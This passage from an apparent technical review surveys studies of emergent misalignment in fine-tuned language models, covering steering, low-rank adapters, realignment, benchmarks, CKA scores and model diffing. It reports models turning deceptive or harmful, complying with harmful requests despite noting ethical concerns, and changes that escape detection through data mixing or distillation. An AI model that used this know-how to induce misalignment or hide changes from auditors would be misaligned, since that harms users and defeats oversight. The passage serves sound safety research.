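| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0 | 27.5 |
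| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3 | 26.7 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to steering, because Vetter and colleagues counted only steering strengths that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent, while the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with the highest rates gave incoherent answers about 18 percent of the time. But the steered Gemma 3 sometimes added that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical, so 62 percent may overstate how much its behavior changed.

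As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The highest rate of misaligned answers that a random feature produced was 0.06 to 0.20 percent on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features. The chosen features' averages are low because most of them had almost no effect. As in GPT-4o, how much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how well steering with it worked.

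A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it. Subtracting the feature that most strongly induced misalignment in Gemma 2 or Qwen failed to realign the fine-tuned versions across all three fields. In Llama, fine-tuning had weakened a feature for the assistant role, and strengthening that feature reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. Fine-tuning and steering can evidently produce similar behavior through different internal changes.

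To learn where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated them. They found text about villains, domination and coercive control, along with sarcastic commentary on many subjects. Fine-tuning on these pages, reformatted as answers to questions, did not cause coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same pages caused it, at rates of up to 10.8 percent. In Gemma 3, the highest rate was 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs written from random pages, so both the subject matter and the format contributed.

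Vetter and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody had caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report doing so with answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but both caused some, so it is unclear how much of the measured effect is specific to bad examples.

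### How low the rank can be

The fine-tuning can also be low-rank. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues misaligned models with as few as half a billion parameters, and in one setup trained only a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice.

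A rank-one adapter on a square matrix in a 5,120-dimensional model has 10,240 trainable parameters, less than a millionth of the model's 14 billion. The change can still be large because the adapter's output is multiplied by a scaling factor, which Rao and colleagues set to 256.

Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing the vector's direction from the activations of several misaligned models trained in different ways made them more aligned. In a model with several rank-one adapters, different adapters could specialize in different kinds of misalignment.

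Raising the rank can weaken the effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of increasing rank, and then by full fine-tuning. They also computed a "persona direction" from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and compared it with the average change in activations that training caused:

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine between activation change and persona direction |
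|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing flawed code. The easiest way to fit the training examples is then to strengthen an existing persona that would write such code, which also strengthens the persona's other behavior. An adapter with more capacity can learn the narrow skill without the rest of the persona.

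They tested this by measuring how a small push along the persona direction changes the training loss, the error that fine-tuning reduces. Before training, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so the push reduced the loss. After full fine-tuning, it was −0.004, so the push no longer helped. The slope along a random direction was about zero. But the slope on secure code before training was −0.37, so most of the initial benefit was not specific to insecure code.

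The account refines an earlier one by Soligo and colleagues. According to *Follow the Gradient*, they argued that general misalignment is a more stable, lower-loss solution than misbehavior confined to the training task. Drake and Eberstadt add that which solution the model learns depends on the training method as well as the data.

Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment. After full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time. GPT-4o also became misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, however, insecure code caused little misalignment at any adapter rank.

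### What training changed besides the direction

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements contradict the claim that training changed only the direction that controls the behavior. That claim is about where two models differ. It doesn't follow from evidence that the direction controls the behavior, which only shows what happens when someone changes activations along it.

With rank-one adapters, the average activation change had a cosine of 0.17 with the persona direction, so about 3 percent of its squared length lay along that direction. The update to each matrix had rank one, but the researchers attached an adapter to every linear layer, so the combined change was not confined to one direction. At rank 32, the share along the persona direction was about 1 percent.

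Much of the rest of the change had little to do with misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along the direction that separates the pretrained model from its instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model moved it back toward the pretrained one. The change had a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80 with that direction, which accounts for roughly 60 percent of its squared length. This happened with both secure and insecure code, and with both adapters and full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models moved as far along this direction as any others and stayed aligned.

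In the rank-32 adapters, the largest part of the internal change was common to harmful and harmless training. The part specific to misalignment was about a fiftieth as large, so looking only for the largest change would have missed it.

The model fully fine-tuned on harmful medical advice gives even clearer evidence that one of the two claims can hold without the other. Erasing the persona direction from this model, in the layers where this worked best, cut misaligned answers by about half, from 21 to 10 percent. Erasing a random direction left the rate near 22 percent.

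But the weight change that produced this model was high-rank. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only its largest components, misalignment rose steadily as they kept more, and approached the full rate only when they kept many. If training had changed just one direction, the first component should have been enough.

Adding a persona direction while a model runs also has a different effect from pushing the model along it during training. The researchers took the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for random directions. But when they pushed a smaller model toward the direction while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code, it became no more misaligned than when they pushed it in a random direction.

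Pushing the model away from the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. In the 7-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice normally led to about 24 percent misaligned answers. Steering away from the persona throughout training raised this to about 50 percent, while random pushes resulted in 15 to 19 percent. Presumably the model learned to rely more heavily on the persona to compensate for the push, and kept doing so after the push stopped. The result held in three training runs.

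For insecure code, by contrast, removing the direction during training reduced misalignment. With rank-32 adapters, 2.0 percent of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent when the researchers removed a random direction. This fits their view that the persona is a shortcut the model can do without when learning to write bad code, but is part of what it learns when trained to give harmful advice.

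### What recurs across fine-tunes

If different bad datasets strengthen the same persona, their persona directions should be similar. Soligo and colleagues successfully erased one direction from several models, which suggests the directions are similar. But Drake and Eberstadt found less overlap when they compared the directions for insecure code and for harmful medical, financial and sports advice.

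A few high-variance directions can make otherwise unrelated vectors look similar. Rescaling the activations so that all directions had equal variance reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest of the six rescaled cosines was 0.27, between code and medical advice, and the others ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Repeated training runs on the same insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so unreliable estimates can't explain the low cosines between directions from different training data.

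The models' behavior also shows that one shared direction is too simple a description of them. Erasing the code direction from the medical model did not reduce its misalignment, even though the code and medical directions overlapped more than any other pair. The difference from Soligo and colleagues' result may come from the choice of training data.

Zhang and colleagues looked for overlap between the activation changes that fine-tuning causes on training prompts and those it causes on unrelated test prompts, without first defining a misalignment direction. After fine-tuning on financial advice or insecure code, they tried to rebuild each test prompt's change from the principal components of the training prompts' changes. With 128 components, the average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual changes was about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt.

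The match improved steadily with more components, so the changes share a subspace of many dimensions, not just one direction. The subspace is still small, since 128 dimensions are only 2.5 percent of the total in these models. The more similarly the original model represented a test prompt and the training prompts, the more similarly their representations changed, especially in the middle layer.

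This overlap helps explain why fine-tuning on one field affects answers in another. It is less clear whether the overlap is specific to misalignment, because the comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on harmless answers. Training on secure code and training on insecure code produced a large shared change in Drake and Eberstadt's models, so harmless training might produce much of the same overlap.

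Some of the components that produce these changes also recur. A transformer's attention consists of parallel units called heads, each of which fetches information from earlier tokens in its own way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice and computed a misalignment direction for each version. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned a later activation toward that fine-tuned model's misalignment direction.

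They ranked 368 heads this way for each model, and three of them appeared in all three top fives. If the top fives were random draws, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. To see whether the heads mattered for behavior, the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five with those the original model would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
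|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. But the top five heads account for less than half of the medical model's misalignment. Replacing a head's output also removes the effects of changes earlier in the model that reach the head through its input, so these heads may only pass along misalignment that training introduced elsewhere. The evidence comes from one small model, one training run per dataset and nine test prompts.

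The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. Transferring their outputs from one model to another recovered, on average, 59 to 119 percent of their original effect on the second model's preference between fixed aligned and misaligned answers.

### Realignment and response length

Emergent misalignment appeared to be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct data. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1 percent with secure code and 0.5 percent with correct health advice. They give the total number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment.

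After 180 steps of retraining, some bad behaviors on a broader set of tests had not returned to their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data seems to have suppressed the general misbehavior while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code.

Rao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can switch a model back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of training on risky advice did not bring it back.

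They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, realignment no longer protected the model against further bad training, and they could misalign it again. This is the result they describe in most detail. They also draw a broader conclusion, that the apparent rapid realignment was largely an artifact of response length.

This means that researchers studying realignment have to match the good and bad answers in style and length before they can attribute recovery to the answers' content. It does not overturn Wang and colleagues' result, which came from an experiment on a different model with no second round of bad training.

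Rao and colleagues also challenged a proposed internal sign of misalignment. Turner and colleagues had reported that a rank-one adapter's vector turns sharply as a model becomes misaligned. To look for such turns, Rao and colleagues took the vector at one training step, subtracted it from the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed the cosine between the two differences. If the vector moves in a straight line, the differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If the vector completely reverses its movement, the cosine is +1.

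A spike appeared around step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The path of an adapter's weights during training was therefore an unreliable indicator of behavior, at least in this model. The steering evidence is separate, since it concerns the effects of changing the activations.

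### Separating misalignment from other faults

A model may score high on misalignment after fine-tuning because it has become less competent or because it already had the fault. Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7 percent before they fine-tuned it, partly because it recommended suicide to users who asked for help with ordinary problems. Training it on harmless human-written data raised the score as much as threefold, mostly by making the same few faults more frequent, whereas training it on wrong advice caused new kinds of misbehavior.

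To separate these causes, Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment.

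For each behavior, they compare the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterward:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always shows the behavior. Dividing by 1 − r makes the same rise count for more when the starting rate, r, was high. Gemma-4-31B, for example, scores 0.425 for deception. The models' deception rates started at 46 to 70 percent, so this corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

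Averaged over behaviors and datasets, Ministral-3-14B changed most, with a score of 0.565. It also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. But lost ability is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 while losing only 1.7 points.

The benchmark excludes incoherent answers, and Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. The remaining answers may not be typical of the model.

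Domingues and colleagues also found that the misalignment rate on the original eight test questions tracked the overall size of the change well (rank correlation 0.84) but often did not show which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original questions across the eight models, but an average score of 0.18 for discrimination.

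At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any behavior, with an average score of 0.001. Its adapters had trained normally and were active during the test. A possible reason is that only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. The adapters changed the MLPs in every layer, but they didn't change how the other 48 layers pass information between tokens. If that is the cause, full fine-tuning might still change the model's behavior.

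## What the scores show when behavior has changed

No published study appears to report CKA, or any similar score, between a language model and a copy with its refusal direction erased, a steering vector added, or a rank-one adapter that makes it misaligned. The claim that a score would miss these changes therefore rests on algebra rather than measurement. Researchers have measured CKA in other models whose behavior changed, and it often fell a long way, but it was hard to tell how much of the fall was related to the behavior.

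### Reasoning data that weakened safety

The most detailed measurements come from Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions, mostly to mathematics and coding problems, each with a long chain of reasoning between special markers. The data contained nothing harmful, though a keyword search flagged 146 examples, nearly all for the word "ricin" in science questions.

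The models answered 300 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. The share of harmful replies rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent in the 3B model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in the 7B model. Judging the same replies repeatedly changed these rates by at most 1.3 points, so noise in the judge can't explain the increase. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge also fell, from 69.1 to 57.9 percent in the 3B model and from 79.5 to 76.5 percent in the 7B model. Scores on hard science and mathematics problems stayed roughly level.

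Almost all the harmful replies began with written reasoning. The original models never used the reasoning markers, but after training the markers appeared in 46 percent of the 3B model's replies to harmful requests and 60 percent of the 7B model's. About 40 percent of those replies were harmful, compared with 2 to 4 percent of the rest. In two-thirds of the harmful replies with reasoning, the model mentioned safety or ethical concerns but complied anyway.

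### CKA on two sets of prompts

Zhu and colleagues computed CKA between each model and its fine-tuned version at every layer, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They did this once for the 300 harmful requests and once for 300 everyday instructions. They then divided one distance by the other:

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that training rearranged the harmful prompts more than the harmless ones. These are some of the results, with layers numbered from 0:

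| Model | Layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B | 15 | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.85 |
| 3B | 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B | 28 | 0.706 | 0.730 | 1.09 |
| 3B | 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B | 5 | 0.926 | 0.944 | 1.33 |
| 7B | 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B | 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |
| 7B | 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

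CKA certainly detected this training. In the 3B model, it fell to 0.459 at the last layer on harmful prompts, which would look like a drastic change on its own, but the distance on harmless prompts was 98 percent as large. Most of the movement there presumably reflects the new style of answering, which affects every kind of prompt. In the last layers of the 7B model, the harmless prompts moved more than the harmful ones.

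The ratio of the distance for harmful prompts to the distance for harmless ones is much more informative than either score alone. In the 3B model it peaks at layer 23, where the distances were 0.181 for harmful prompts and 0.080 for harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues took layers 20 to 26 of this model and layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model to be the layers where training had most affected safety.

Choosing those layers still took some judgment. The ratio at layer 6 of the 3B model is nearly as high as at layer 23, but the researchers dismissed it as noise because both distances in that ratio are tiny. In the 7B model, layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 have ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, about the same as layers 15 and 16, which they selected. The sample of 300 prompts also inflates CKA because it is small for models with at least 2,048 dimensions, and the inflation may differ between the two sets.

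A more basic limit is that the ratio points to safety only because the researchers chose harmful requests as one of their two sets of prompts. Someone who didn't know which behavior had changed wouldn't know which sets to choose.

The training used rank-16 adapters on seven matrices in each layer, or 252 adapters in the 3B model. Although each update was low-rank, the activations at the last layer ended up arranged very differently. The formulas for a single edited direction do not describe such a change.

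### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhu and colleagues trained two probes at each layer to find out what the models had lost. One distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an accuracy of 0.98 in both models before and after training, so the models still encoded whether a request was harmful.

The other probe covered only the harmful requests and predicted whether the model would refuse them. After training, it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers conclude that the models still represented harmfulness, but that this no longer led them to refuse. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

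The refusal probe's result is weaker than it sounds because the probe had little accuracy to lose. The original 3B model refused 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" would have been right about 91 percent of the time. At layer 18, the first layer where the probe beat that baseline, its accuracy was 92.3 percent against 91.7, a difference of about two prompts.

The fine-tuned models also still declined some requests. Roughly four in five of the 3B model's replies and three in four of the 7B model's were not harmful. A likely explanation is that whether these models decline is now determined during their reasoning, as in the models Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, and so can't be read from an activation at the end of the prompt. If so, CKA at that token would also miss much of what changed.

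### Holding one direction still

The researchers then tested whether movement along a single direction contributed to the harm. They took 520 harmful requests and followed each with a standard refusal and, separately, with the start of a compliant answer. The difference between the two average activations gave a safety direction ŝ for each layer. The displacement of an activation along it is

d = (h′ − h) · ŝ

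where h is the original model's activation and h′ is the fine-tuned model's on the same input. A negative d means the activation moved away from refusal.

They repeated the fine-tuning with one extra term in the loss, the average of d² over chosen layers, multiplied by 0.5. Squaring penalizes movement either way along the direction, while movement perpendicular to it costs nothing directly. They computed the penalty on the reasoning examples themselves, by running each one with the adapters switched on and off, so the training still contained no safety data. The outcome depended heavily on which layers they penalized:

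| Model | Penalized layers | Harmful replies | Safety test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | none | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 7B | none | 25.3% | 76.5% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |

In the 7B model, penalizing the five layers selected by the ratio brought harmful replies below their original rate. In the 3B model, penalizing the corresponding seven layers was not enough. It nearly eliminated the displacement in those layers, but displacement in later layers was as large as before. Safety returned to its original level only when the researchers extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, all of which have a ratio above 1. In the 7B model, extending the penalty to layers with a ratio below 1 made the model less safe again.

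This is good evidence that movement along one direction contributed to the change in behavior, even though most of the movement that CKA measured was unrelated to safety. Applying an equally strong penalty along a random direction would help show how much the result depends on the particular direction. The penalty also reduced performance on the science test, where the penalized models scored 2.7 and 4.5 points lower than the models fine-tuned without it.

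The two models also became safer in different ways. With the penalty, the 3B model reasoned before every reply to a harmful request, and the share of those replies that were harmful fell from 42 to 10 percent. The 7B model reasoned before only 18 percent of such replies instead of 60, and when it did reason, it was about as likely to give a harmful reply as before. So the penalty seems to have made the larger model safer largely by suppressing the reasoning that the training was teaching.

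Displacement along the safety direction is also not a reliable measure of safety by itself. In the last three layers of the 7B model, it averaged about −104 both with and without the penalty on layers 15 to 19, but only one of the two versions was safe. Zhu and colleagues attribute such large values to activations being longer near the output.

They also report rank correlations between displacement and harm across prompts of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. These figures cover only the prompts whose harmfulness score changed, about a third of the total. The positive sign is puzzling because a positive d means movement toward refusal. A positive correlation with rising harmfulness would therefore contradict the paper's account, unless the researchers subtracted the scores in the opposite order.

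### Where safety did not decline

The effect did not appear in most of the other models that Zhu and colleagues tried. After training on the same kind of reasoning data, Gemma 3 4B's rate of harmful replies fell from 12.7 to 5.0 percent. Ministral 3 3B's rate fell from 34.0 to 30.7 percent, but its accuracy on the science test dropped by more than half. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's rate fell from 7.0 percent to 6.3 percent in one training run and 4.7 percent in another. That model hardly ever used the reasoning markers after training, which may be why its rate did not rise.

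When the researchers trained the 3B model on a different mathematics dataset, without marked reasoning, its rate rose only from 10.0 to 12.7 percent, and its reasoning scores fell. They count the effect as present only if safety declines while the model keeps its reasoning ability, and only two of their settings met that standard. The safety measures did not always move in the same direction. Gemma's accuracy on the safety knowledge test dropped by 8 points while its replies became less harmful.

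These models could have provided the missing baseline, but the published CKA profiles cover only the two models that became more harmful. If CKA fell just as far in the 14B model, a score of 0.46 at the last layer would be an ordinary result of learning to reason rather than a warning sign.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

In the 3B model, layers 33 to 35 had the lowest CKA, yet safety recovered without any penalty on them. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found a similar mismatch on ordinary tasks. After full fine-tuning for sentiment classification, question answering and translation, CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers in all four models, which ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B.

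The researchers estimated the importance of every connection between a model's components to see which parts each task relied on. They replaced key words in the input with a mask and approximated how much the output would change if one connection carried the signal from the masked input. The 400 most important connections alone preserved at least 90 percent of the original performance. Replacing the signals in those connections cut performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random ones.

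The important connections clustered in a few layers, which were generally not the layers that had changed most. The paper describes the relationship between importance and change as weak but gives no correlation coefficient. Its main comparison uses changes in attention, with CKA as a supplementary check. The result means that a chart of CKA by layer is a poor guide to which layers contain the important connections. It doesn't show that the changes in the last layers had no effect, because some mismatch is expected when a fine-tuned model still depends on parts it inherited unchanged.

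The size of a change to the weights can be just as uninformative. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that it did not consistently predict how much a model's other abilities decline when the model learns a new task. The divergence between the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on the new task did predict this decline consistently. A curve based on that divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in language models and 96 percent in a small image classifier. The study did not directly test refusal or values.

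### CKA and the width of an update

If rank determined how far the score fell, updates of the same rank should lower it by similar amounts. Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test in *SliceFine*. Their method trains only a slice of a few neighboring rows or columns in each weight matrix. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for 100 steps on recognizing paraphrases. They then fine-tuned it on six tasks with slices 1, 3, 5 or 7 rows or columns wide, and computed CKA before and after.

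On the two paraphrase tasks, CKA stayed high in the final layer even with wider slices. On the sentiment and grammatical acceptability tasks, it fell as the slices widened, especially in the upper layers. The effect of a given width on the activations therefore depended on how much the task differed from what the model had already learned. The model's output probabilities also changed more on the sentiment and grammar tasks, so CKA and behavior changed together here.

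Kowsher and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing the values. They call the width of a slice its "rank", which can differ from the rank of the final weight change. An update to three columns has a rank of at most three, but the method moves the slice to new positions during training, so the accumulated update can have a higher rank.

### System prompts and changes in output

The best evidence that CKA can track behavior comes from *The System Prompt Illusion*, in which Usama and Chang studied 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations with and without a system prompt, using 20 system prompts and 100 ordinary queries. They measured the depth of the change as the share of layers in which CKA dropped below 0.95, and the effect on behavior as how little the wording of a model's replies overlapped between system prompts.

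In models where system prompts changed more layers, the replies also varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.761. The correlation was still 0.645 when the researchers left out formatting prompts, which change the wording of replies almost by definition.

They also tested whether the layers with low CKA affected the output, using ten coding queries and measuring how much of each reply looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the activations from the run without a system prompt changed the replies more at the five layers with the lowest CKA than at the five with the highest.

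So a large fall in CKA can accompany a real change in what a model writes. But the correlation is across models, so it doesn't establish that, within one model, the prompts that lower CKA most are those that change its behavior most. Word overlap also captures style better than values, since two replies can share most of their words and give opposite advice.

The results for different kinds of prompt are more relevant to low-rank changes. On average, across the 14 smaller models, CKA fell below 0.95 in these shares of the layers:

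| Kind of system prompt | Share of layers |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instructions | 4.9% |

Usama and Chang infer that models encode safety instructions, but that the instructions don't deeply affect what the models do. A probe identified the category of the prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent, so the instructions affected the activations. But none of the 100 queries was chosen to test refusal, so there was little for the safety prompts to change. The same prompts might have had a much larger effect on responses to harmful requests.

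The way the study computed CKA could also miss some changes. It compared the arrangement of the tokens within each query and then averaged over queries. If a safety prompt shifted every token in a query by the same vector, as a steering vector does, CKA would stay at 1. The study's threshold would also count a fall to 0.96 as no change, even though that is far outside the noise. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

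Prompts telling a model to be restrictive and a prompt telling it that it had no restrictions produced almost the same CKA profile across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. The researchers read this as evidence that both kinds of prompt use the same computational pathways. But each profile measures only how far the activations moved from a run without such a prompt, and equal movements in opposite directions could give the same numbers. The profiles may also match simply because adding any short instruction to an ordinary query has this effect.

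Using Procrustes distance would not have changed the overall results, since it correlated with CKA at 0.99 in this study. But the prompts often altered many layers substantially, so this correlation doesn't show whether the two scores would give similar results for a small change along one direction.

### Similar activations and different answers

The same two researchers, Usama and Chang (2026), found no such agreement between CKA and behavior when they compared separately trained models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For pairs drawn from 14 of the models, CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where the two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. It was highest, at 0.959, on problems both models got wrong.

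Part of this gap could come from sample size, because CKA tends to be higher on smaller samples and the number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair. In a control, pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. A high score between separate models can evidently come from their architecture and the inputs, even when neither has learned anything.

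A derivative and its base are much more closely related than these pairs, so the particular numbers don't carry over. But the comparison shows that a CKA of 0.95 doesn't reliably mean two models will answer alike.

### Predictions for the unmeasured cases

For steering, the algebra determines CKA only at the steered layer. *The System Prompt Illusion* predicts that steering should lower CKA in more layers than any system prompt could, and proposes testing this next.

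When someone erases the refusal direction at every layer, the differences could build up and lower CKA further than the single-layer formula suggests.

The prediction is least certain for a rank-one adapter that causes misalignment, because most of the activation change that Drake and Eberstadt measured lay outside the persona direction. The rank-16 adapters in the 3B model lowered CKA below 0.5 at the last layer. A rank-one adapter with a large scaling factor might also lower CKA substantially, for reasons largely unrelated to misalignment.

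## Comparisons that reveal a low-rank change

A similarity score reduces a whole layer to one number, so it can't show which way the activations moved, but subtracting one model's activations from the other's can. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing. The simplest version averages the difference over many inputs, which gives the mean shift that CKA discards. Researchers also look for inputs that only one model groups together, or train a dictionary of features on both models at once. Most of these methods work only if the change alters the activations at least slightly on the inputs that the researcher happens to run.

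### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through models before and after fine-tuning. The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over the passages to get one vector per position.

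They translated each vector into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last activation into a score for every token, directly to the vector. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vectors to its activations while it answered 20 unrelated requests. They call the whole method the activation difference lens.

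CKA is unaffected by this average difference, because centering removes it, just as it removes a steering vector. CKA can detect the other changes that fine-tuning usually makes to the activations.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become misaligned after training on harmful advice, and six gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering changed a joke about a barista into one about cat coffee.

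To measure how much these results revealed, the researchers gave them to GPT-5, let it send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. GPT-5 identified the broad aim for 91 percent of the models with the lens, but for 39 percent without it, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the specific details right for 30 percent of the models with the lens and 1 percent without it.

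The lens requires the weights of both models, but no knowledge of the fine-tuning data. It also takes little compute. A later token can't affect an earlier token's activation, so each model has to process only 50,000 tokens, plus whatever the steering requires.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share a subject, a model can reduce its error by shifting every activation toward that subject. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

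Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. One ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the broad aim. With the mixed data, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

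Later work suggests that mixing in unrelated data is a less reliable way to hide a change. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways and matched them for how often they showed behaviors such as recommending Italian food. They examined the differences mainly with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behavior harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. Their results for steering, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues did, were too sparse to settle the question.

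When a clean model learned a behavior by distillation, from the outputs of a model that already had it, the oracles identified the behavior 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for directly trained models. The average difference could therefore reveal little about a distilled model that still behaves differently.

The constant part of a change can be informative even before the user types anything. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a network trained to describe activations in plain language. Given the difference in activations between a secret-word model and its original, the network named the word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that opens every conversation. At those tokens a model has the same activation for every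 prompt, so centering leaves only zeros and CKA is undefined.

The method needs a describer trained for the model being studied, and these were available for four models, at one layer each. It was also worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment.

### Misalignment directions in four model families

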